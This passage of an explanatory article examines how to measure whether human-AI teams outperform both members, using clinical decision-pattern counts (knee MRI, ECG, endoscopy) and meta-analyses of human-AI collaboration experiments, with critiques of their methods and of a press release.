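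Suppose participants learn only that an AI is 80% accurate, and it then reports a broken bone. If half of all scans show a break, and the AI is equally accurate on broken and healthy bones, the chance of a break is 80%. If only one scan in ten shows a break, the AI flags 8 of the 10 breaks in every hundred scans, along with 18 of the 90 healthy bones. The chance of a break is then 8 in 26, or 31%. Participants who do not know how common breaks are cannot tell whether they should follow the AI, so neither following it nor overruling it shows bias.

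Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which answers could be right or wrong. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from all 39, but only 10 experiments gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Only 7 clearly paid participants by the same rule used to evaluate them. In some experiments, participants had enough information but it was misleading, most often because the researchers quoted the AI's accuracy from earlier tests and then showed cases on which its accuracy was higher or lower. Researchers who select cases to match human and AI accuracy can easily make this mistake.

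Even well-informed participants can look worse than they are if researchers judge them by outcomes. As Jessica Hullman noted in a 2023 blog discussion, most researchers would call it overreliance when someone sensibly follows an AI that turns out to be wrong.

This criticism does not invalidate the comparison of scores. A properly randomised experiment can still show that an AI made people more accurate, or that a team beat both its members, under the instructions participants received, but it cannot show that participants used the AI poorly if they lacked the information to use it well.

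One objection is that doctors rarely know such probabilities exactly and rely on their experience instead. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who counts on this experience is also testing whether it matches the data in the experiment. They suggest collecting people's own predictions and treating them as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark does. A hospital that only wants to know whether a tool works can give its radiologists whatever information they will have in practice, but it should be careful about blaming them if the result is disappointing.

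Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal participant before recruiting real ones. If even an ideal participant would barely beat the AI, as in the fake hotel review task that Guo and colleagues analysed, the researcher should change the task or the cases.

### Why small studies set the bar too high

The aggregate benchmark is the better of two measured scores, and chance tends to make it too high. Let H and A be the accuracies that a study measures for the human and the AI alone, and let h and a be their true accuracies. The larger of H and A is never below H, so over many repetitions of the study its average is at least h. By the same argument, its average is at least a. Therefore:

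average of max{H, A} ≥ max{h, a}

The average measured benchmark is strictly higher than the true benchmark if chance can affect which member scores higher. When h and a are equal, and the two measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s, the measured benchmark is too high by s/√π on average, or about 0.56 × s. The table shows the average measured benchmark when one person and one AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. The true benchmark is 80% throughout.

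| Number of cases | Both truly 80% accurate | Human truly 70%, AI truly 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| 200 | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.7% | 80.0% |

The problem is worst when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, which is also when a team tends to have the best chance of outperforming both. If each member is truly 80% accurate and the team is truly 83% accurate, the real gain is 3 points, but the gain measured in a study with 50 cases would be slightly negative on average. Averaging the gains from many small studies does not solve this, because the benchmark is biased upward in all of them.

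The error makes the team look worse, so it cannot explain a win like the one in the inventory experiment. A researcher who tests several versions of a team and reports only the best makes the opposite error, because luck probably helped that version the most.

To test the gain, a researcher can compare the team with the human and with the AI separately, and claim complementarity only if the team is significantly better in both comparisons. Requiring both results does not increase the risk of a false claim. If the team is no better than the AI, the researcher would wrongly claim complementarity only if the comparison with the AI gave a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time at the usual threshold. A researcher who tests several versions of the team does need to correct for the number of comparisons. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes this correction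 when comparing three human-AI arrangements with both the human alone and the AI alone. All three arrangements beat both, although the human and the AI alone were almost equally accurate.

It is best to report the difference between the team and each member with confidence intervals, so that readers can see which member was harder to beat. If the researcher wants to generalise to other people and cases, the analysis should treat both the participants and the cases as samples.

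### What to record

A hospital can measure an AI system's accuracy using only the system's outputs and the correct answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring complementarity also requires the human's own predictions, the team's final answers, any predictions that changed along the way, and the rules for how the person used the AI. The record should be detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened.

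If people answer before seeing the advice, the researcher should keep the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for every case, because average scores don't show who corrected whom. Campagner and colleagues base their analysis of complementarity on combinations of these answers. Useful records also include how long each decision took, which version of the AI people used, what prompt it received, and what participants were told and paid.

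Publishing the individual answers lets other researchers ask new questions. Guo and colleagues reused the data from the 2021 experiment in this way, and so did Riedl and Weidmann.

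## Finding out why a team won or lost

When radiologists using an AI system score lower than the system alone, they may have followed bad advice or rejected good advice. These problems call for opposite remedies, but the team's score does not show which one occurred. A hospital that has kept each radiologist's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can count how often each problem occurred.

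### The eight patterns

Campagner and colleagues give each decision a three-digit code. The digits stand, in order, for the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On a yes-or-no question, 101 means that the human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human kept their answer.

The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two medical datasets. In one, medical professionals judged the activity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, from short endoscopy videos. In the other, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans. Both groups answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

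| Pattern | What happened | Ulcerative colitis | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | All three answers were wrong | 182 | 82 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 52 | 1 |
| 010 | The human kept a wrong answer against correct advice | 345 | 238 |
| 011 | The human switched to correct advice | 174 | 46 |
| 100 | The human gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 141 | 21 |
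| 101 | The human kept a right answer against wrong advice | 494 | 202 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 15 | 11 |
| 111 | All three answers were right | 2,933 | 947 |
| Total | | 4,336 | 1,548 |

These counts determine all three scores. The human was right in the patterns that start with 1, the AI in those with 1 in the middle, and the team in those that end with 1. In the colitis data, the human scored 82.6%, the AI 80.0% and the team 84.2%, so the team achieved complementarity. In the MRI data, the human scored 76.3%, the AI 80.2% and the team 77.3%, so the team beat the human but not the AI.

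To see where a difference comes from, let each code stand for its share of all decisions. The team's accuracy is 001 + 011 + 101 + 111, and the AI's is 010 + 011 + 110 + 111. Two of the patterns appear in both sums and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The same thing happens with the human's accuracy, which gives:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = (001 + 101) − (010 + 110)

team accuracy − human accuracy = (001 + 011) − (100 + 110)

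The team's net gain over the AI is the number of cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision was right, minus the number where the AI was right and the final decision was wrong. In the colitis data, the team made (52 + 494) − (345 + 15) = 186 more correct decisions than the AI, and (52 + 174) − (141 + 15) = 70 more than the human.

In the MRI data, the team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI: (1 + 202) − (238 + 11) = −46. The radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times but also overrode it 238 times when it was right.

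### Human correction and AI correction

Four of the eight patterns cover the cases on which the human and the AI disagree and the human settles on one of the two answers:

| | Final decision sides with the human | Final decision sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human right, AI wrong | 101 | 100 |
| Human wrong, AI right | 010 | 011 |

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions by comparing the patterns in each column. Human correction holds if 101 is more common than 010, meaning that when the team sides with the human against the AI, the human is more often right than wrong. AI correction holds if 011 is more common than 100, meaning that the AI is more often right than wrong when the team sides with it against the human.

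Their main theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and teams that keep every answer on which the human and the AI agree. Such a team achieves complementarity if and only if both conditions hold, as they did for Dr Adams in the earlier example. If the team never departs from a shared answer, 001 and 110 are both zero, and the two equations become:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = 101 − 010

team accuracy − human accuracy = 011 − 100

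When the AI is more accurate than the human, human correction alone is enough for complementarity, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human. Similarly, AI correction alone is enough when the human is more accurate.

Real people sometimes reject an answer that both they and the AI gave. In the colitis data, this turned a wrong answer into a right one (001) 52 times and a right answer into a wrong one (110) 15 times. The net gain of 37 is more than half of the team's lead of 70 over the human. Campagner and colleagues show that the two conditions still guarantee complementarity if 001 is at least as common as 110, although a team may then achieve it without meeting both. If 110 is more common, complementarity requires both 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 to be greater than 110 − 001.

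### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. Three, on colitis, bleeding and inflammatory lesions, came from one study of 274 medical professionals. The other four involved knee MRI scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity), spinal X-rays and videos of growths in the bowel.

| Dataset | Human | AI | Team | Right and wrong overrides (101 and 010) | Right and wrong switches (011 and 100) |
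|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 and 9 | 38 and 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 and 345 | 174 and 141 |
| Bowel growths | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 and 251 | 827 and 540 |
| Inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 and 350 | 184 and 61 |
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 and 238 | 46 and 21 |
| ECG | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 and 102 | 71 and 12 |
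| Bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 and 649 | 376 and 75 |

The team beat the human in all seven datasets, but achieved complementarity only in the top three. AI correction held everywhere. Human correction failed in the bottom four. (The three wins are against the aggregate benchmark, so they do not conflict with Ferrario's proof that choosing between two answers cannot beat the case-by-case benchmark.)

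The X-ray team had the largest gain, even though it rejected correct shared answers more often than wrong ones (16 to 10). That difference of 6 hardly mattered, because the team made 36 more right overrides than wrong ones and 33 more right switches than wrong ones.

### The "dominance trap"

In all four datasets without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the people using it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors. One remedy they propose is to slow people down by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's.

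The counts do not fit this explanation. People who rely too much on an AI give up correct answers, but the radiologists in the MRI data did so only 21 times, while they kept a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times. They kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements with the AI and ended up correct in 248 of the 507, slightly fewer than expected from coin tosses. Their main problem was that they listened to the AI too little. In the other three datasets, people also kept wrong answers against correct advice far more often than they gave up correct ones, by 102 to 12 for ECGs, 649 to 75 for bleeding and 350 to 61 for inflammatory lesions. Everyone in the seven datasets had given their own answer first, so this remedy was already in place when the four teams fell short.

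Nor is there clear evidence that a stronger AI made people behave differently. Two tasks from the same endoscopy study show how similar behaviour can lead to opposite results:

| | Inflammatory lesions | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 34.5% | 33.5% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Human right when the two disagreed | 42.6% | 55.0% |
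| Complementarity | No | Yes |

Participants handled the AI's advice slightly better in the task where they failed to achieve complementarity. The outcomes differed because the AI was right in most disagreements about inflammatory lesions, while the humans were right in most of those about colitis. If people override an AI equally often, more of their overrides will be wrong when the AI is better.

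A strong AI can make complementarity harder to achieve without making people less careful, as in the double-counting model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The order in which people saw the advice seems to have mattered more than the AI's advantage in the MRI and ECG experiments. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares the results above with those from a second condition, in which people saw the AI's answer alongside the case and did not have to answer first.

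| | Knee MRI | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 70% |
| Team, own answer first | 77% | 66% |
| Team, advice shown with the case | 84% | 82% |

The AI was equally accurate in both conditions, yet the teams that immediately saw its advice did better than both the AI and unaided people. In the ECG experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to the two conditions. In the MRI experiment, the same radiologists worked in both conditions but read a different half of the scans in each, so differences between the halves could explain some of the gap.

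Explanations may also have contributed to the poor MRI result. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) took the radiologists who answered first and grouped them by experience and by whether they saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. Accuracy was 84% to 85% without the map and 73% to 80% with it. The samples were small, the difference was not statistically significant, and the scores are hard to reconcile with the overall 77.3% in the later analysis. Still, they are another reason to doubt that the AI's accuracy alone determined the result.

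### Why appropriate reliance is not enough

The colitis team achieved complementarity even though its members accepted correct advice only a third of the time. Campagner and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people accept correct advice more often than they reject it (011 > 010) and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it (101 > 100). The colitis team met only the second condition.

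Complementarity and appropriate reliance can give different results when one member is right in most of the disagreements, because they compare different patterns in the table of disagreements above. Reliance measures compare the patterns within each row, which show whom the team followed when a given member was right. Human and AI correction compare the patterns within each column, which show who was right when the team followed a given member.

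A team can also rely on the AI appropriately and still make more errors than the AI would alone. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 50 of 100 scans, and the AI is right on 40 of those. The radiologist accepts correct advice on 30 of the 40 and resists wrong advice on 8 of the other 10, so she passes both reliance tests comfortably. But she overrode the AI wrongly 10 times and correctly only 8 times. If she keeps every answer they agree on, the team makes two more errors than the AI alone. This result is arithmetically possible, but none of the seven datasets contains a case like it.

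When a task has more than two possible answers, the patterns can also hide differences in what people do after rejecting wrong advice. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI whose explanations let them tell perfectly when it is right. Both follow it in exactly those cases, so their reliance is close to perfect, but Avery's expected score is 82% and Blake's is 55%. The difference must come from the images the AI gets wrong, where they still have to choose among the other 999 categories after rejecting its answer.

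### How much the conditions explain

Campagner and colleagues present human and AI correction as the conditions under which synergy emerges. For a team that keeps all shared answers, however, human correction means the same thing as beating the AI, so a failure of human correction cannot explain why the team lost to the AI. The seven datasets cannot test the theorem, because the accounting holds for any set of counts. A hospital also cannot use the conditions to predict the result of a trial, because it cannot check them until it has the final decisions and the correct diagnoses.

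The dominance trap is a testable claim about cause and effect. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people a weaker or a stronger AI and compare how often they caught its errors. The seven datasets don't provide this test because they differ in specialty, type of case and participants, as well as in the AI's accuracy.

The researchers also simulated the AI in five of the seven experiments, including all four in which the team lost to the AI. For example, they set its accuracy at 80% in the MRI experiment and 70% in the ECG experiment. A simulated AI is useful for studying how people respond to advice, but it may not make the same mistakes as a real system, so it may share more or fewer errors with people than a real system would.

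The two datasets with real AI systems both showed complementarity, but neither result is straightforward. The X-ray dataset is small. *Five Degrees of Separation* describes 16 orthopaedists who each read 18 images, which matches the 288 decisions in the counts. The human outperformed the AI by only three decisions. With so few images, the large gain might not carry over to other X-rays.

The result for bowel growths depends on how researchers score the AI. The data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists watched 504 videos and decided whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. The AI's output could change from one frame to the next, and sometimes never settled on a clear diagnosis. The 72.9% in the table comes from counting an output as an error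 whenever an endoscopist found it uncertain or did not notice it. These outputs make up more than half of the AI's supposed errors, so in many of the 954 "right overrides" there may have been no clear advice to override.

When Reverberi and colleagues used an algorithm to interpret the output instead, the AI's accuracy was 79.3% with uncertain outputs counted as errors, less than one point below the team's 80.2%. Leaving out the uncertain outputs raises the AI's accuracy to between 84.5% and 84.9%, depending on who interprets the output, but a fair comparison would then need the team's score on the same videos.

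The endoscopists also gave their first and final answers at least two weeks apart. Some would probably have changed their minds on a second viewing even without the AI. This may be one reason why 418 of their final answers were right after they and the AI had both been wrong, or wrong after both had been right (patterns 001 and 110), compared with one in the ECG data.

A team's win or loss may also be due to chance. In the inflammatory lesion task, the team made 21 fewer correct decisions than the AI out of 4,480. Even if every decision were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 26, so the result is compatible with a tie or a small win. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same people judged the same 30 cases. In the ECG experiment, 21 people read 20 ECGs and could revise each answer once after the advice and again after an explanation. That would produce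 420 first answers, but the table is based on 840 decisions, so each first answer apparently counts twice.

### What a hospital can do with the counts

The counts are most useful for choosing what to fix. The radiologists in the MRI study wrongly overrode the AI in 238 cases. They would have beaten it if they had accepted its advice in 47 of those cases and kept all their correct overrides. Warning them about relying too much on AI could have made their results worse.

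In other settings, such a warning might help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77.0% of the correct ones but also 61.0% of the wrong ones, so they needed help recognising the AI's mistakes.

To find out what might help, a hospital has to look at more than whether answers were right. Reverberi and colleagues also asked endoscopists how confident the AI seemed. When endoscopists had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. Overall, the AI was right in 91% of the cases where it seemed very confident and 67% of those where it seemed very unsure, so its apparent confidence was a useful clue. The endoscopists seem to have judged this confidence from how steady the AI's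 output was, without any explanation of its reasoning. A developer could make such information easier to see.

Another option is to let someone else settle the disagreements. *Five Degrees of Separation* simulated a procedure in which a second reader, who has seen neither answer, decides whenever the first reader and the AI disagree. If H is the accuracy of an unaided reader, A is the AI's accuracy and all errors are independent, the expected accuracy is:

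H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers the cases that the reader and the AI both get right. The other two cover disagreements that the second reader settles correctly. With H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, as in the MRI study, the formula gives 87%, the same as the simulation with the radiologists' actual answers. About a third of the scans would need a second reading. For ECGs, where unaided readers were right only 54% of the time, this method did worse than the AI alone, with a simulated accuracy of 63% compared with the AI's 70%.

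A hospital should also check what kinds of errors produce each pattern. Reverberi and colleagues found that experts were more likely than novices to accept the AI's advice when it wrongly identified an adenoma. The experts may have been sensibly cautious, since missing an adenoma can be more harmful than treating a harmless growth as one, but in the counts their choices look like poor judgment. Counting missed adenomas and false alarms separately would help distinguish the two.

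Identifying the full set of patterns requires people to give a first answer before they see the advice, and asking for one may have been part of the problem in the MRI and ECG experiments. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* suggests that hospitals should still collect first answers from time to time, even if people do better when they see the advice immediately. This would show whether radiologists are losing their skills or starting to accept more wrong advice, although they may behave differently in these periods than they usually do.

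A separate unaided group can provide some of the same information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines an AI tool for reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. The researchers counted the cases in which aided reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unaided reviewers were right, and those in which aided reviewers followed a correct recommendation and unaided reviewers were wrong. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones. A court cannot tell from these counts whose mind the tool changed, but it can tell which kinds of wrong recommendation to warn its reviewers about.

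## What the pooled experiments show

In the inventory experiment the team beat both of its members, while the radiologists reading knee MRIs did worse than the AI alone. To find out which result is more typical, researchers use meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one average. The two largest meta-analyses of human-AI teams, one from 2024 and one from 2026, both found that, on average, people do better with an AI than without one, but teams do worse than whichever member is better alone.

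### How a meta-analysis combines different experiments

One experiment may measure the percentage of correct diagnoses and another the error in a price estimate. Before averaging such results, researchers convert them to a common unit, usually Hedges' g:

g = (team's average score − comparison score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A small correction then removes a bias in small samples. The comparison score is the score of the human alone when measuring augmentation, and the score of the better member alone when measuring complementarity. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

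If a team scores 75%, its better member scores 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is −0.5. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same gap gives a g of −1. A hospital therefore cannot tell from g alone how many extra errors to expect.

The average gives more weight to more precise results. In the simplest model that allows for real differences between experiments, the weight of each result is:

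weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + variance of the true effects)

A true effect is the result an experiment would give with an unlimited number of participants. When true effects differ widely, the second term is much larger than the first, so a small experiment counts almost as much as a large one. Many experiments also contribute several results, for example by comparing each of three AI-assisted groups with the same unaided group. These results are not independent, so both meta-analyses use a model that groups them by experiment.

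### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments and supplied 370 effect sizes (values of g).

| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
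| Team minus AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Team minus the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team minus the worse member | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The first row shows augmentation, and the third shows that teams failed, on average, to achieve complementarity. Teams can outscore both people and AI systems on average and still score below their better member. Suppose a person scores 90% and an AI 60% in one experiment, the scores are reversed in another, and the team scores 85% in both. The person and the AI each average 75%, which is 10 points below the team's average, but the team is 5 points below its better member in each experiment.

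Across these experiments, always using a team would have been better than always using a person, and possibly better than always using the AI. The only approach that clearly beat the teams was using whichever of the two performed better alone in each experiment, which an institution can do only if it has measured both.

The average stayed negative, between −0.28 and −0.19, when the researchers left out one paper at a time, so it does not depend on any single paper. They found no sign that journals had favoured particular results on complementarity. But for augmentation, less precise results tended to show larger benefits. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. The average for complementarity may be slightly too low, because chance inflates the better of two measured scores.

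On decision tasks, in which people chose between options or gave a number, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks, such as writing text, the average effect was positive but uncertain (g = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48), because it came from only 34 effect sizes. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

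The losses on decision tasks came from questions with two possible answers (−0.53) and from numerical estimates (−0.81). When people chose among more than two categories, the average was 0.11, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.39. The result for numerical estimates is surprising, because averaging two estimates can produce an answer better than both. Only 24 effect sizes came from numerical estimates, but they suggest that people often fail to take advantage of this.

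### Which member was stronger

The clearest difference was between experiments in which the AI was better alone and those in which the human was:

| | AI stronger (249 effect sizes) | Human stronger (121 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus human alone | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Team minus the better member | −0.54 | 0.46 |

When the human is stronger, the human is the better member, so both rows measure the same thing. The two figures in that column differ only because they come from separate statistical models that also included the other experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only the experiments in which the human was stronger, both figures were 0.39.

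A stronger AI was associated with more augmentation and less complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 points that still left them below the AI alone. People identifying birds gained only 9 points, from 81% alone to 90% with the AI, but their combined score was higher than either achieved alone.

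The two endoscopy tasks showed that the same response to advice can succeed with a weaker AI and fail with a stronger one. This can explain the pattern even if people who are better at a task are no better at judging when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that they are better at both, which may be true.

Explanations, confidence scores and participants' expertise made no significant difference to either augmentation or complementarity. On average, results were about as good in experiments with explanations as in those without, though explanations could still matter in some cases.

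### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages. The release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis.

| | Augmentation | Complementarity |
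|---|---|---|
| 2024 meta-analysis | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) |
| 2026 update | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

In the update, the 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.61 for augmentation and −0.52 to −0.18 for complementarity. Generative AI has therefore not changed the overall pattern. In the 2024 analysis, average complementarity rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues treated as a possible sign of progress. The update does not support the idea that this trend continued, although it covers different tasks and systems.

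The update's average for complementarity is based on much less evidence than its average for augmentation. In 2024, a paper had to report the AI's own score to be included. The update dropped this requirement, and only 171 of its effect sizes, or about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. They come from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks than other researchers do, so nobody can tell from these data whether the other 91% would have shown complementarity.

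The smaller sample is also more sensitive to unusual results. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged 8 of the 54 experiments as outliers. Without them, the average rises from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero. We can therefore be more confident that the average is negative than about its exact value, and we can't conclude that complementarity has become rarer since 2024.

As in 2024, people gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. In the update, teams beat humans alone by a wide margin only in those experiments. In 2024, teams also clearly beat humans alone when the human was stronger than the AI, but this has not clearly happened again with generative AI.

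#### Division of labour and explanations

Teams did better on both measures when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.005 for augmentation and 0.031 for complementarity). The 2024 analysis had only four effect sizes of this kind, with an average of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one clear success among them, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it had used to assess a patient, and the AI then made a new assessment that was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another experiment, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. Dividing the work helps only if each part goes to the member who does it better. The AI also made the final assessment in the therapists' case, so the result does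 not apply directly to teams in which a person makes the final decision.

Explanations were associated with more augmentation in the update (p = 0.002), unlike in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar finding for complementarity. This pattern would be expected if explanations made people more willing to follow a stronger AI, but whether that happened cannot be determined from the averages.

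All of these comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features often occur together. For example, experiments that divided the work may also have used different tasks or more skilled participants. A p-value of 0.031 is therefore weak evidence.

#### How far to trust the automated review

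The agents started with 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and accepted 420 after looking for the full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from a different company recheck random samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. The mismatches at the full-paper stage occurred because the model could not open the paper. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose data it checked.

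These checks are reassuring but small. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost 10% of all papers. Missed studies are even harder to rule out. If 1% of the roughly 13,000 records rejected at the first stage were eligible, the review would have lost about 130 papers, and a sample of 30 could easily include none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different AI models may make similar mistakes and call for larger independent audits.

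The review also excludes preprints. Because peer review takes time, its averages partly describe models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Whether feedback turns losses into wins

The negative average might reflect how researchers run experiments more than what teams can achieve. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most participants never had a chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included outcome feedback, where participants learn the correct answer after deciding. The typical participant attended one session and made about 30 decisions.

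Berger and colleagues then compared complementarity with and without feedback. They used a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, including some that allow for publication bias. Each Bayes factor in the next table compares how well the data fit a nonzero effect with how well they fit no effect. A value of 1 favours neither, a value below 1 favours no effect, and values above 10 usually count as strong evidence for an effect.

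| Experiments | Average g | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.40 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.02 |
| With explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.14 |

The strongest finding is that teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member. The evidence that teams with both did better is only moderate, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. Separate Bayes factors measure the evidence that feedback was associated with a difference. This evidence was strong among experiments with explanations (21), weak overall (2.36), and slightly against a difference among experiments without explanations (0.59).

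One possible reason is that an explanation draws attention to particular features of a case, and feedback lets people learn whether those features show that the AI is right. Without feedback, an explanation may only make the AI more persuasive.

However, no study in the analysis randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in other ways. One example is the 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, which is one of only four that combined feedback with explanations and supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback. Its teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, but on cases chosen to make people and the AI about equally accurate. Explanations also did not significantly improve scores, even though everyone received feedback. The teams' success is therefore poor evidence that feedback and explanations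 work well together.

The data also include little evidence about learning itself, because only 3 of the 10 papers with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. If feedback works by teaching people when to rely on the AI, the advantage should grow as they see more cases, but an average over the whole experiment cannot show that growth.

Berger and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations help only when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. This hypothesis is plausible, but a comparison between experiments isn't enough to establish it. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, while keeping the AI and the cases the same.

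#### The press release

The researchers' institute publicised the study in October 2026, after it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Max Planck Neuroscience (2026) gave its press release the title *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. The release calls the earlier meta-analysis's verdict "overly pessimistic". It correctly reports that teams with both feedback and explanations "tended to outperform" their better member, and that feedback alone made no clear difference. It also says that no study varied feedback experimentally and that causal conclusions need new experiments.

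The release gives no effect sizes, intervals or Bayes factors, so a reader cannot tell that the evidence for losses without feedback is much stronger than the evidence for wins with it. The headline also presents human learning as an established cause of success. The reanalysis uses the same experiments as the 2024 meta-analysis, so it does not overturn the finding of an average loss. It offers a possible explanation for that loss and a reason to think that better-designed teams could do better.

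### What a negative average means for one hospital

The results vary far too much for a hospital to conclude from the average of −0.23 that its own team will do worse than its better member. I² estimates the share of variation in results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than from chance in sampling participants. For complementarity, it was 97.7% in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the update.

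Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) also estimated the size of the real differences, which I² does not measure. The true effects had an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive. Similarly, 140 of the 315 observed effect sizes for decision accuracy, or 44%, were positive. The inventory team's success is therefore not unusual and does not contradict the average.

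The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 shows how precisely the researchers know the average, not where a new team is likely to fall. On the same bell-curve assumption, 95% of true effects would lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, a range that includes both very bad and very good teams.

The same kind of calculation suggests that about a third of the true effects are positive when the AI is the stronger member of the team, and about 70% when the human is. A hospital whose AI is more accurate than its radiologists therefore has more reason to doubt complementarity, but not enough to rule it out.

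Even these figures are only a rough guide. They describe the experiments that researchers chose to run, so a hospital cannot assume that its team is a random draw from them. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, and in 65 of them the "AI" was a simulation that the researchers controlled. The averages are most useful for deciding how sceptical to be of an untested claim. A vendor who assumes that adding a doctor to an accurate AI will make it more accurate is relying on an assumption that has failed more often than not. A hospital with good measurements of its own team, on its own scans, should give those measurements much more weight than the averages.

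### Two medical trials in which the AI scored highest

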